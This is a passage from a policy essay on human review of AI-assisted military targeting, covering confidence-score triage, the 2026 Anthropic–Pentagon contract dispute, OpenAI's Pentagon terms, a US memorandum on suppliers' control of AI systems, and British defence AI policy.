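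The other 40 errors are among the 800 nominations that nobody examines, and they may be the worst ones to miss. Software tends to report low confidence when its input is blurred, contradictory or unfamiliar, but the entry for the school in Minab seems to have been none of these. A program that compared its coordinates with the database would have found a clear match with a naval base.

Confidence scores are therefore a sensible basis for giving some cases extra review, but it is dangerous to use them to exempt any case from review. An armed force could send low-confidence steps to people during the analysis and still require an examination of every nomination before a strike. It could also send cases for review for reasons that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as old data, a nearby school, or a target who is a named individual. Checking a random sample of the high-confidence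 cases would show whether the scores are reliable.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic tried to impose a human-only requirement on its customer, the Pentagon. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI companies to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract went further than the law by barring the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded that Anthropic remove these restrictions, and the company refused.

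Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, but he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove essential to defence. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this.

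The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of doing either and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Its main objection was that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a company should not be able to veto an operation. It also feared that a supplier might withdraw a system in the middle of a war because it disliked how the military was using it.

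In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against Anthropic. It designated the company a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI, a competitor. Anthropic went to court.

The supplier had a point about the weapons restriction, and the Pentagon had one about the surveillance restriction. The weapons restriction rested on what the product could safely do, much like a manufacturer's load limit on a crane, which does not usurp the builder's authority. The surveillance restriction was closer to a political judgement about what the law ought to forbid. The Pentagon had a stronger argument there that such judgements belong to Congress, although that is less reassuring when Congress has not made them. Neither side's argument fully explains the supplier's punishment, since a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere,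 as the Pentagon promptly did.

The dispute also concerned less of the military's work than the publicity suggested. Anthropic objected to weapons that act with no human involved in the decision, but not to decision support, and Claude reportedly ran inside Maven during the war on Iran. An officer who approved forty names without reading the files would have complied with Anthropic's terms, because a person approved them.

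According to the extracts it published, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's use of its models for all lawful purposes, with conditions. The Pentagon may not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or to take over other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under those rules. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it added wording against the deliberate use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

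OpenAI's condition on weapons depends on rules that the government writes. It requires human control only where department policy does, and Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate levels of judgment. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the parties signed, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. Outsiders cannot check this without the full contract, but if OpenAI is right, the rewrite that Trump ordered in June could leave its models under a stricter rule than the Pentagon's other software.

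The June memorandum makes another attempt like Anthropic's much harder. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, or disable or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though waivers of up to a year are possible. Many people read the policy, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, as a response to Anthropic. Taken literally, the policy could also rule out a useful safeguard in which a supplier's software produces no nomination until an officer has opened the evidence, because this would give the supplier some power to prevent the software's use. The Pentagon could solve this by requesting the feature and keeping control of it.

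A contract is a weak way to secure a human-only requirement, because it binds only one supplier, its terms are usually secret, and the customer can switch to another supplier. The Pentagon evidently had other models to choose from. In a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, the Pentagon's AI chief said under oath in June that a government version of the company's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven's work during the war on Iran, in which forces used over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

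### The military case against fixed rules

Commanders have good reasons to resist fixed rules, the strongest of which is the speed of combat. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. A rule requiring human approval for each attack would also let an enemy stop a drone from attacking by jamming its radio link. Flexible wording such as "appropriate levels" lets the Pentagon require little human involvement in such cases and much more when it targets an individual in a city.

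These examples justify exceptions for defence and for some fighting at the front, but not hurrying over targets that cannot move. An armed force that can pay for a Tomahawk for each building can also pay the few reviewers needed to check those targets beforehand. The Senate committee's tiers seem the right kind of answer because they would set the level of judgment for each type of system before anyone is under fire.

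Arguments based on enemy practice are harder to weigh. The White House complains that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, and officers reasonably fear losing to a force that acts faster. The value of speed depends on what it achieves. The slower side in a duel between drones may lose the battle, but a force that bombs the wrong buildings sooner has wasted its missiles, killed people who were no threat to it, and probably made the war harder to win. Checking a target against a second source can therefore help the attacker as well as civilians, at least when the target will still be there the next day.

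Defenders of the present system also point out that commanders already answer for what their forces do. The memorandum repeats this and leaves accountability within the chain of command instead of giving it to an outside regulator. But a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' violations only if he knew or had reason to know of them and failed to act. If the software gives him only a score and a short summary, he has less reason to know that anything is wrong. Command responsibility works better when other rules ensure that the commander receives the evidence and any warnings about it. Even then, it applies only after people have died, and only if somebody investigates.

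One military objection is that staff tend to obey an unworkable rule only on paper. If an officer has to confirm a second source for 400 targets in a day, he will learn to tick the box without checking, which leaves false records as well as unchecked targets. A legislator can reduce this risk by limiting the duty to planned attacks and making the force pay for the reviewers. It would also help if an inspector occasionally checked the second source.

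### British policy

Britain has avoided some of the American difficulty by writing its policy about AI instead of weapons. In June 2022, the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which sets out five principles covering the effect on people, human responsibility, understanding of the system, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. A more detailed directive, JSP 936, followed in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, so it covers programs that summarise intercepted messages as well as drones, and it requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for it.

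The ministry rejects weapons systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This phrase is no more precise than the American one, and perhaps less so, because "involvement" is a weaker word than "judgment". The officer with forty names is certainly involved, whether or not that officer exercises judgment. The British government has also declined to define autonomous weapons, partly to avoid the kind of arguments the Pentagon has over which systems its definition covers.

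Britain is bound by Article 57 as a party to the treaty, and its policy has the better scope. But the policy lacks a measurable condition, such as a second source or a minimum record of what the reviewer saw. The need for one will grow, because the government promised in its 2025 defence review to build a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons much as Maven does. The ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its own policy documents, and it will have to keep much better records of the targeting web.
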